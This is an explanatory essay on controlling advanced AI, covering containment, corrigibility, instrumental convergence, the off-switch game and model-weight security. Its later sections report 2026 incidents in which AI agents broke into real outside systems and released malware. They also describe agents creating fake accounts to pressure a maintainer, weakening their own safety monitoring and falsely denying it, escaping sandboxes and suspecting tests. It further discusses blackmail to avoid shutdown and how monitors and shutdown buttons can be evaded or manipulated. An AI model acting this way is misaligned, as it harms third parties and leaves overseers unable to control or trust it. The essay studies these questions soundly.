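Bostrom considers capability control useful early in development, but only as a stopgap. According to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said that people could not keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time", since it might trick its human gatekeepers. Containing one system also does not stop a less careful developer from releasing another. *Superintelligence 13* therefore compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to find a solution but does not solve the problem.

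*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), sets this out as a formal argument that people need ways of designing an intelligent system's values, because they can control it either by containing it or by selecting its motives, and containment is ineffective. At most, this proves that motivation selection is necessary, not that it will work. If it might fail, even imperfect containment is worth having. According to *Superintelligence 14*, Bostrom thinks the question is which set of methods suits the situation, and that domesticity and boxing go together well because a domestic system might not want to leave its box.

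How much a container helps depends on how well it holds a system that is trying to get out. If there is a 10% chance that a system has dangerous goals, and the container would hold such a system half the time, the chance of a dangerous escape falls from 10% to 5%. A trouble-free year with a well-behaved system would be little evidence of how often the container would hold a dangerous one. Bostrom's point is that the benefit shrinks as systems get better at escaping. But a container that can hold only moderately capable systems still protects people from them. *Superintelligence 13* also suggests that a contained AI might be nearly as useful as a free one with the right goals, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

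### What the undecidability proof rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If such a program, called Halt, existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program that takes the code of any program, uses Halt to find out whether that program stops when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. When run on its own code, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so Halt cannot exist.

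Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm. They assume, for the sake of contradiction, that a program called Harm can always determine whether running a program R on data D will hurt people.

1. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and afterwards does something harmful.
2. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so it hurts people if and only if T stops on I.
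3. By checking HaltHarm, Harm would reveal whether T stops on I. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So no general test for harmfulness exists. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Anyone trying to contain such a program would then face the halting problem again.

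To meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, a container must block every harmful run and allow all the others. A container that blocks everything is safe, and so is one that allows only actions with a proof of safety, provided that the proofs' assumptions are true. Both would block some harmless actions, which makes them less useful, but the theorem does not rule them out. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept a small error rate. They do not say that any of the errors must be missed dangers, and a cautious enough design could make them all false alarms.

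*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), raises a different objection, that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs while engineers build particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

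One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a simple computing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, and about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, using methods suited to the particular machines.

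An engineer can guarantee something about a program without understanding it. Suppose an unknown and possibly very intelligent program sets the heating in a building, and a separate circuit raises any setting below 15°C to 15°C and lowers any setting above 25°C to 25°C. The setting stays within those limits whatever the program computes, even if it can simulate every other program. This works because the limits are easy to state and check. Nobody has an equally simple limit for a system that writes software or advises a government, where an output that looks harmless may do damage in some circumstances.

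Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They think that restricting programs and inputs enough to verify them would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that solving even those problems does not require a system to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also simulate any program, yet we do not usually call people unpredictable in principle. But CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice. For a particular system, the difficulty is finding a restriction that engineers can prove it obeys, that prevents serious harm, and that leaves the system worth using.

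### Three hard cases

An AI that runs a national electricity grid might follow every order immediately and accept any change to its program, yet make plans that no engineer can understand. Such a system is under control by the 2015 standard of repair, but only partly so by the Singapore standard, because its operators can intervene but do not know when they should. Engineers would call it controllable but not observable. Its obedience is still useful because the operators can shut it down as a precaution, though they would be acting on a hunch. They may also struggle to give it good instructions if its best options are ones no human has considered.

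Even if engineers understand an AI system perfectly, they have less control over it when the country depends on it. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which Brian Clegg suggested that people could always pull the plug on an AI, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. In this case, that would also cut off the hospitals. If a shutdown would cost $10 billion, operators who weigh the costs will leave the system running until they expect it to do more than $10 billion of damage. Backup arrangements, such as staff who can run the grid by hand, reduce the cost of a shutdown and so restore some control without changing the AI.

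*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as the consequential capabilities of AI minus people's means of controlling them. It notes that even limited systems, not only superintelligent ones, can be hard to control when people use them at scale or connect them to important decisions. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the gap is a shorthand rather than something to calculate. It also fits the grid poorly, because the AI's abilities and the operators' tools could both stay the same while growing dependence on the AI made the tools too disruptive to use.

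In a final case, someone orders the grid system to cut power to a hospital, and it refuses. Asimov's Second Law allows a similar refusal, since robots must obey people unless an order conflicts with the First Law. Whether the refusal is a loss of control depends partly on who gave the order. If the developers trained the system to refuse such orders, a user who cannot override it is being limited by the developers' control. But if the developers try to remove the rule and the system resists, they have lost control, even if the rule is a good one.

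A system that declines the order but still accepts shutdown leaves the operators free to act by other means. If it instead locks them out of the control room to protect the hospital, it takes the decision away from them. A robot under Asimov's First Law might do this, because the law forbids allowing harm through inaction. Researchers therefore define corrigibility by how a system responds to correction and shutdown, so a corrigible system need not obey every order.

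### The word in official texts

Microsoft took a similar position in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). In Bostrom's terms, training a model on such a code would be motivation selection, mostly by direct specification, with the aim of keeping people able to stop the model. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

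Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also favours capability control. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports his argument that an advanced model is like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. He wants an authorised person to always be able to stop a model mid-task. That safeguard would be most valuable if the model's training had failed.

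Governments have been vaguer about what control means. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that fits all five meanings of control. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent's wording also covers both a human in the loop, such as an officer who approves each strike, and a human on the loop, such as an officer who supervises a hundred drones and has a few seconds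 to object.

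## Why a capable system might resist correction: the argument and the evidence

An off-switch gives people control only if the system leaves it alone. Several researchers have argued that a capable system would have reasons to interfere with its own off-switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system's capability does not determine its goals.
2. Staying in operation, keeping its present goals and gaining resources would help a system achieve almost any goal.
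3. A sufficiently capable system will recognise this and act on it.
4. Such a system will therefore resist correction, unless its makers design it not to.

### Capability and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls step 1 the orthogonality thesis. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis could therefore hold even if every fully rational being would recognise certain moral truths and act on them, because a machine could be excellent at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

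The thesis is hard to deny, but it is about which systems are possible, and people will not choose among those at random. Bostrom himself thinks that competent designers could make a system's goals predictable, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers it a fair objection that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible goals. He also thinks it fair to ask why a machine needs desires at all, since most technology works without them. Step 1 is only the claim that greater intelligence would not correct a system's goals, not an estimate of how often those goals will go wrong.

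### Why most goals might favour staying on

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) made an early case for step 2. It argues that advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

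Bostrom accepts the idea behind AI "drives" but dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims all file tax returns to avoid trouble, he points out, though nobody has a drive to do it. He prefers the term "instrumental goals", which an agent pursues because they help with almost any final goal. A system with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the system still exists and still has that goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival for software. A program that can copy itself may lose little when someone deletes one copy. Retraining every copy to want something else would be a great loss by the program's present standards, so it might resist correction even if it accepts shutdown.

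Modest goals do not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but a system with no better use for those resources would keep checking.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) cites a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of this step, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. People fear death because evolution favoured ancestors who feared it, and machines have no such evolutionary history. Omohundro's argument is compatible with this difference because it does not involve fear. In Stuart Russell's version, a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch the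 coffee if it's dead.

Russell's reply works only for a system that plans about its own operation. A chess program, however well it plays, does not protect its power cable, because it considers only positions on the board. An agent that works on a computer for hours may well come across the software that monitors it. LeCun's objection is therefore much more convincing for narrow programs than for the general agents that the industry is now building.

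### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the claim about "most goals" into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each, and ask which actions are best under most ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose an agent will end up in one of ten permanent states, of which one is shutdown and nine involve staying on. Across all the ways of assigning ten different rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth. In the rest, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. The general proof uses the same symmetry. For every set of rewards that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of two states produces another set that favours staying on, and there are more ways to stay on than to be off. Turner and colleagues apply this to the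 video game Pac-Man. If an arbitrary score replaced the usual one, it would in most cases still be best to avoid the ghosts, because death leads to a single frozen screen while survival leaves thousands of outcomes within reach.

The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly, observe their world completely, and care about the long term. An agent that cares only about the next step has no bias toward seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up, drops the assumption of perfect choice. It applies to decision procedures that people could redirect from one outcome to another by changing their settings, including any procedure based on the expected value of outcomes. But both results concern the number of possible goals or settings that lead to power-seeking, and neither estimates which ones training will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge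 that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that rewards which never encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

Gallow counts differently and calls the thesis "mostly false". He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. Unlike the agent in the ten-state example, Sia may care about how things happen as well as how they end. It might want to calculate digits of pi but also dislike interrupting the calculation to seize a power station. In a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, so Sia is as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on.

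Gallow does find some biases in longer sequences of choices. In one of his examples, a different prize is on offer each day, and Sia can take it and end the game or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia waits on the first day with probability 90%, as in the ten-state example. But Gallow denies that a preference for further choices amounts to a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again after each round it survives. If its desires are random, Sia is more likely to choose roulette, because more plans begin that way.

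The example is sound, but an ordinary off-switch works the other way round, since a system has no further choices once it is switched off. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. If the three possible outcomes are equally likely to be Sia's favourite, the odds are two to one against accepting the change, because two of the three require keeping its desires. Gallow concedes that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change what it wants. His objections are strong against his main target, Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. He and Bostrom are much closer on the narrower claim about resistance to correction than the words "mostly false" suggest.

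Other philosophers reject even the bias towards keeping goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it does not violate this requirement. This may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that plans ahead still has the goal when it considers whether to allow the change, and it can foresee that the goal will go unmet if it does. Engineers can reasonably worry that such an agent will resist, even if giving in would not be irrational.

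Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that some actions would "promote" a goal, so it needs an account of what promoting means. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two accounts from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence.

### From a useful thing to a likely action

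Step 3 is the claim that a capable system will act on these reasons. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise them, but Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk.

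Resisting correction can also set a system back. Suppose a task is worth 100 points to a system, and the system estimates a 5% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would gain it 5 points on average. If the delay and the risk of getting caught would lose it 10 points, the system does better to leave the switch alone. If they would lose it only 1 point, disabling the switch would gain it 4 points overall.

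Gallow warns against assuming that these drawbacks will shrink as systems become more capable. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and by step 1 we do not know what the agent wants. This is a good objection if the agent's goals really are random. It is weaker for systems that people train to finish tasks, because delay and failure are drawbacks for them almost by definition, and they are getting better at avoiding both.

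If steps 2 and 3 hold even partly, then by step 4 the designers have to solve the problem. Researchers have proposed two main ways to remove the system's reason to resist. One makes the system unsure what people want, and the other compensates it for being switched off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the decision as a game between a robot and a human who can press its off-switch. The robot moves first and has three options. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action to the human and wait for permission. Its only aim is to benefit the human, but it isn't sure how good the action is for her.

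Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the action being worth +10 and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges perfectly, she permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because her decision gives it information it lacked.

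Real people make mistakes. If the human wrongly blocks a good action or wrongly permits a bad one with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*. That exceeds 4 only while *e* is below one third. The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
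|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | *e* is below 33% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2*e* | *e* is below about 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never; a perfect judge only makes it a tie |

A robot that is certain of its goal, and of how well the action serves it, gains nothing by deferring. It loses something whenever the human might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result, and they also derive a formula for beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

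Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting at once and switching itself off. E[π′] measures how closely the human's permission follows the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from a discerning human when it is more uncertain, and expects to lose more from being overruled when its opinion is stronger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

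The robot should not always defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. But a system that wrongly regarded competent adults as toddlers would resist their correction for the same reason.

Making the robot as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an overconfident system will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system can choose from. The robot's uncertainty may also not last. As the table shows, the more it learns about people, the less reason it has to wait for them. If it has other ways to find out what they want, it might even disable the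 switch, investigate, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Human error can also come from missing information. Suppose the robot knows that a dangerous-looking step is safe but cannot show the human why. She would be reasonable to block it, but the robot would count this as a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases. The whole analysis also assumes that the robot wants only what is good for the human, which is much of what alignment research is trying to achieve. The game explains why a well-meaning system might accept correction, but offers little protection against a system with other aims.

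### Paying a system to accept shutdown

The other proposal does not require the system to care what people want. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a system with a normal goal, U_N, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which takes over when someone presses a button. A system that expects to score higher on U_N will try to prevent the press, and one that expects to score higher on U_S will try to bring it about. Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, adds a compensating amount θ to remove the difference:

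- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N;
- if someone presses it, U = U_S + θ, where θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

If normal operation is worth 100 on average and shutdown is worth 10, then θ is 90. Adding θ to the value of shutdown gives the system an expected value of 100 in either case, so it has no reason to give up even 1 point to disable the button.

But an indifferent system also has no reason to give up 1 point to repair a broken button. If it builds a successor, it does better to leave out the shutdown mechanism when that saves even a little effort. Soares and colleagues wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to anything the system builds, and indifference does not achieve this.

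The formula can also reward manipulation. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning 100 or 0. If people press the button at random, the system's expected payoff is 50. If the system can arrange for them to press it only when the project fails, every case without a press is a success, so E[U_N | no press] is 100. The compensation then raises the payoff for failures to 100 as well, so the system's expected payoff is 100 although the project has not improved. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best outcome as a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off, whereas their own robot has a reason to keep the switch.

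### What agents did in 2026

In 2026, several developers and a government institute reported that AI agents had exceeded their limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. Before these reports, critics could object that the argument that a capable system might resist correction concerned only hypothetical systems.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Such incidents are therefore rare overall, but in most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity. When Anthropic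 recreated elements of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one exercise. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

The models in the four incidents behaved differently. Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. In reruns, clearer signs that the surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model also persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, but it ended its attack as soon as it realised its mistake. It may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. An early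 version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, during tests that deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

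In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

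Two cases at OpenAI bear more directly on control. The company briefly paused its most advanced training in September, and said in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

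Later models have done better in tests. Anthropic measured how often its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, or container. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop is encouraging for the "unless" in step 4 because it suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour within months. But Mythos 5.2 is also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it is being tested. In a separate AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

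### Resistance, recklessness or bad instructions

Flawed tasks and unclear instructions are a fairly innocent explanation for some of this behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had accidentally set its agents tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed them towards more extreme attempts. The testers had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because they assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack. If unclear instructions were the main cause, clearer ones should have made a large difference. Opus 4.7 did attack much less often when there were hints that it lacked permission, but telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real outsider made no difference. Vague instructions also don't explain why an OpenAI agent gave a false account of what it had done.

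Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness. In its view, the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. This explanation fits the four incidents better than either alternative. But Anthropic has an interest in a reading that makes its models look careless rather than hostile, and it has already had to revise its account once. In July it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It has since given METR, an outside evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation.

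A system deliberately resisting control would probably hide its actions from its overseers, protect itself across different tasks, or treat correction as an obstacle. The closest examples are OpenAI's cases and the fictional dilemmas from 2025 in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. But the early Opus 4.6 tried to stop working, and the internal research model stopped without being told to, so neither behaved like a system determined to stay in operation.

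Recklessness is compatible with the argument for instrumental goals. Omohundro and Russell described a machine that removes whatever stands between it and its task, which doesn't require it to hate its makers or fear death. An agent that weakens its monitoring to finish a job fits that description. The incidents are decent evidence that a task alone can lead an agent past the limits people set, but much weaker evidence that an agent would fight a direct attempt to correct it. In the four cases Anthropic disclosed, the models worked without human intervention between their actions, so nobody tried to stop them in the middle of a run.

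What the models wrote may not reveal which explanation is right. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitors to the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

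## Security against outsiders and against the system itself

The 2015 agenda treated security separately from control because it focused mostly on human opponents. A capable AI system complicates that separation because outsiders may want to steal it or use it to get at something else, and it may also carry out attacks itself. Claude models, for example, entered systems during tests, and people would have called this a security problem if human hackers had done it.

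Security engineers usually try to protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies these aims to companies that develop AI. Copying a model breaches confidentiality. Tampering with its training data or hijacking an agent, which lets an outsider use the agent's permissions, breaches integrity. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in an isolated area until software and people have checked it, but they concede that even the best checks are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

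Russell and colleagues proposed containers to guard against attacks by the AI system itself. They expected ordinary security tools to help, such as software that detects unusual behaviour or searches for exploitable flaws. The barriers in a good container keep intruders away from a model and also make it harder for the model to reach the outside world.

### What a stolen copy escapes

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains why they are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 for a billion tokens (about 750 million words). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but companies find that harder to keep secret than the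 weights.

The maker's monitoring, usage limits and off-switch run on the maker's own computers, so they don't affect a stolen copy. The copy keeps whatever good behaviour the maker trained into it, but the thief can train it further. If the maker later discovers a dangerous fault, it can withdraw its own version but not the stolen one. RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered, and it cites news reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

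Theft can also weaken a developer's control over the copy it still has. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it finds signs that its new system deceives testers. It can stop work for almost six months and still be ahead. If the rival steals the system, the lead is gone, and the rival can move ahead while the developer makes repairs. The developer may never find out about a theft, so fear of one could be enough to keep it from stopping.

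### Levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The lowest, SL1, protects only against amateurs. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Common outside attacks, but not insiders | Industry best practice throughout; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
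| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted ways of using the weights; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Critical protections in hardware; limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

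The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one gigabyte a day leave the building, copying the model out would take 2,000 days, even for someone with every password. Some of the experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. A company whose model writes a billion words a day for customers has to send out about six gigabytes of text daily, so it could not operate under a one-gigabyte limit.

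The experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. In the nonprofit's March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They focus on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. Contributors include security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the draft states that contributing does not imply endorsement.

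Protection of this kind would be expensive, and it could also restrict how developers train models. The most protected areas, which hold the weights, would each have to fit in one building, with strict limits on the data passing between them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several data centres. They also doubt whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

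Guarding a model's weights does not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for research secrets, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A spy can pick up some of these secrets from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect them, because a valuable idea may fit into a paragraph.

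### Where the developers stood in 2026

The level each leading company has reached is not publicly stated anywhere, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the speaker can only estimate it. It is fairly safe to conclude that none had reached SL5 by late 2026, since the people planning for it still expected to need two or three years and the AI chips on sale lacked some features it requires. It is much harder to tell whether any had reached SL3 or SL4.

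In July, the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employees' accounts, according to Harjas (2026) in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. In October, researchers at another startup, Cathedral, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

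Also in October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI's statement is reassuring about the weights, but a recorder in a meeting room would be much better suited to capturing plans and research secrets.

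A company can keep its model weights isolated even if its salary records are easy to reach, so these cases do not show that anyone could have stolen a model. They are more worrying for research secrets, which staff discuss in messages and meetings. They are also a biased sample, because startups have strong reasons to publicise a successful break-in, while a foreign intelligence service would want to hide one. The lack of any known theft of weights from these two companies is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

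### Christiano's case for security first

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, thinks AI companies should secure their models before making them much more capable. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point during such rapid progress. Slowing down at that stage would be painful, partly because the systems, or the techniques for building them, might leak or be stolen. He therefore wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect both the systems and the techniques.

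Timing is the least certain part of Christiano's argument. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he called his forecast for the full automation of AI research "extremely uncertain" and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. The link between theft and control does not depend on the date, but his case for pausing immediately does. If superintelligence were ten years away, companies could improve their security without stopping their research.

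It is quite plausible that someone would steal such a system. States would have a strong motive, and small startups have already broken into parts of two leading companies. But a stolen model is less useful to a thief with fewer chips. Suppose the thief has a fifth of the developer's computing power and progress is proportional to computing power. If the developer stops for two months, the thief makes only as much progress as the developer would have made in about 12 days. A theft would therefore not rule out a short stop, although progress is not simply proportional to computing power, and a thief can do harm with the model as it is.

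Christiano's argument also assumes that whoever obtained the system would be less careful than the developer. That is likely if the thief is in a hurry and does not know about faults the developer has found, but it is not certain, since a foreign government would also have reasons to fear a system it could not control.

Openly released models limit what security can achieve. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published the weights. In mid-2026, open models were about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. At an ordinary pace of progress, even perfect security for closed models would therefore keep most abilities from outsiders for no more than about a year, a modest benefit for such expensive protection.

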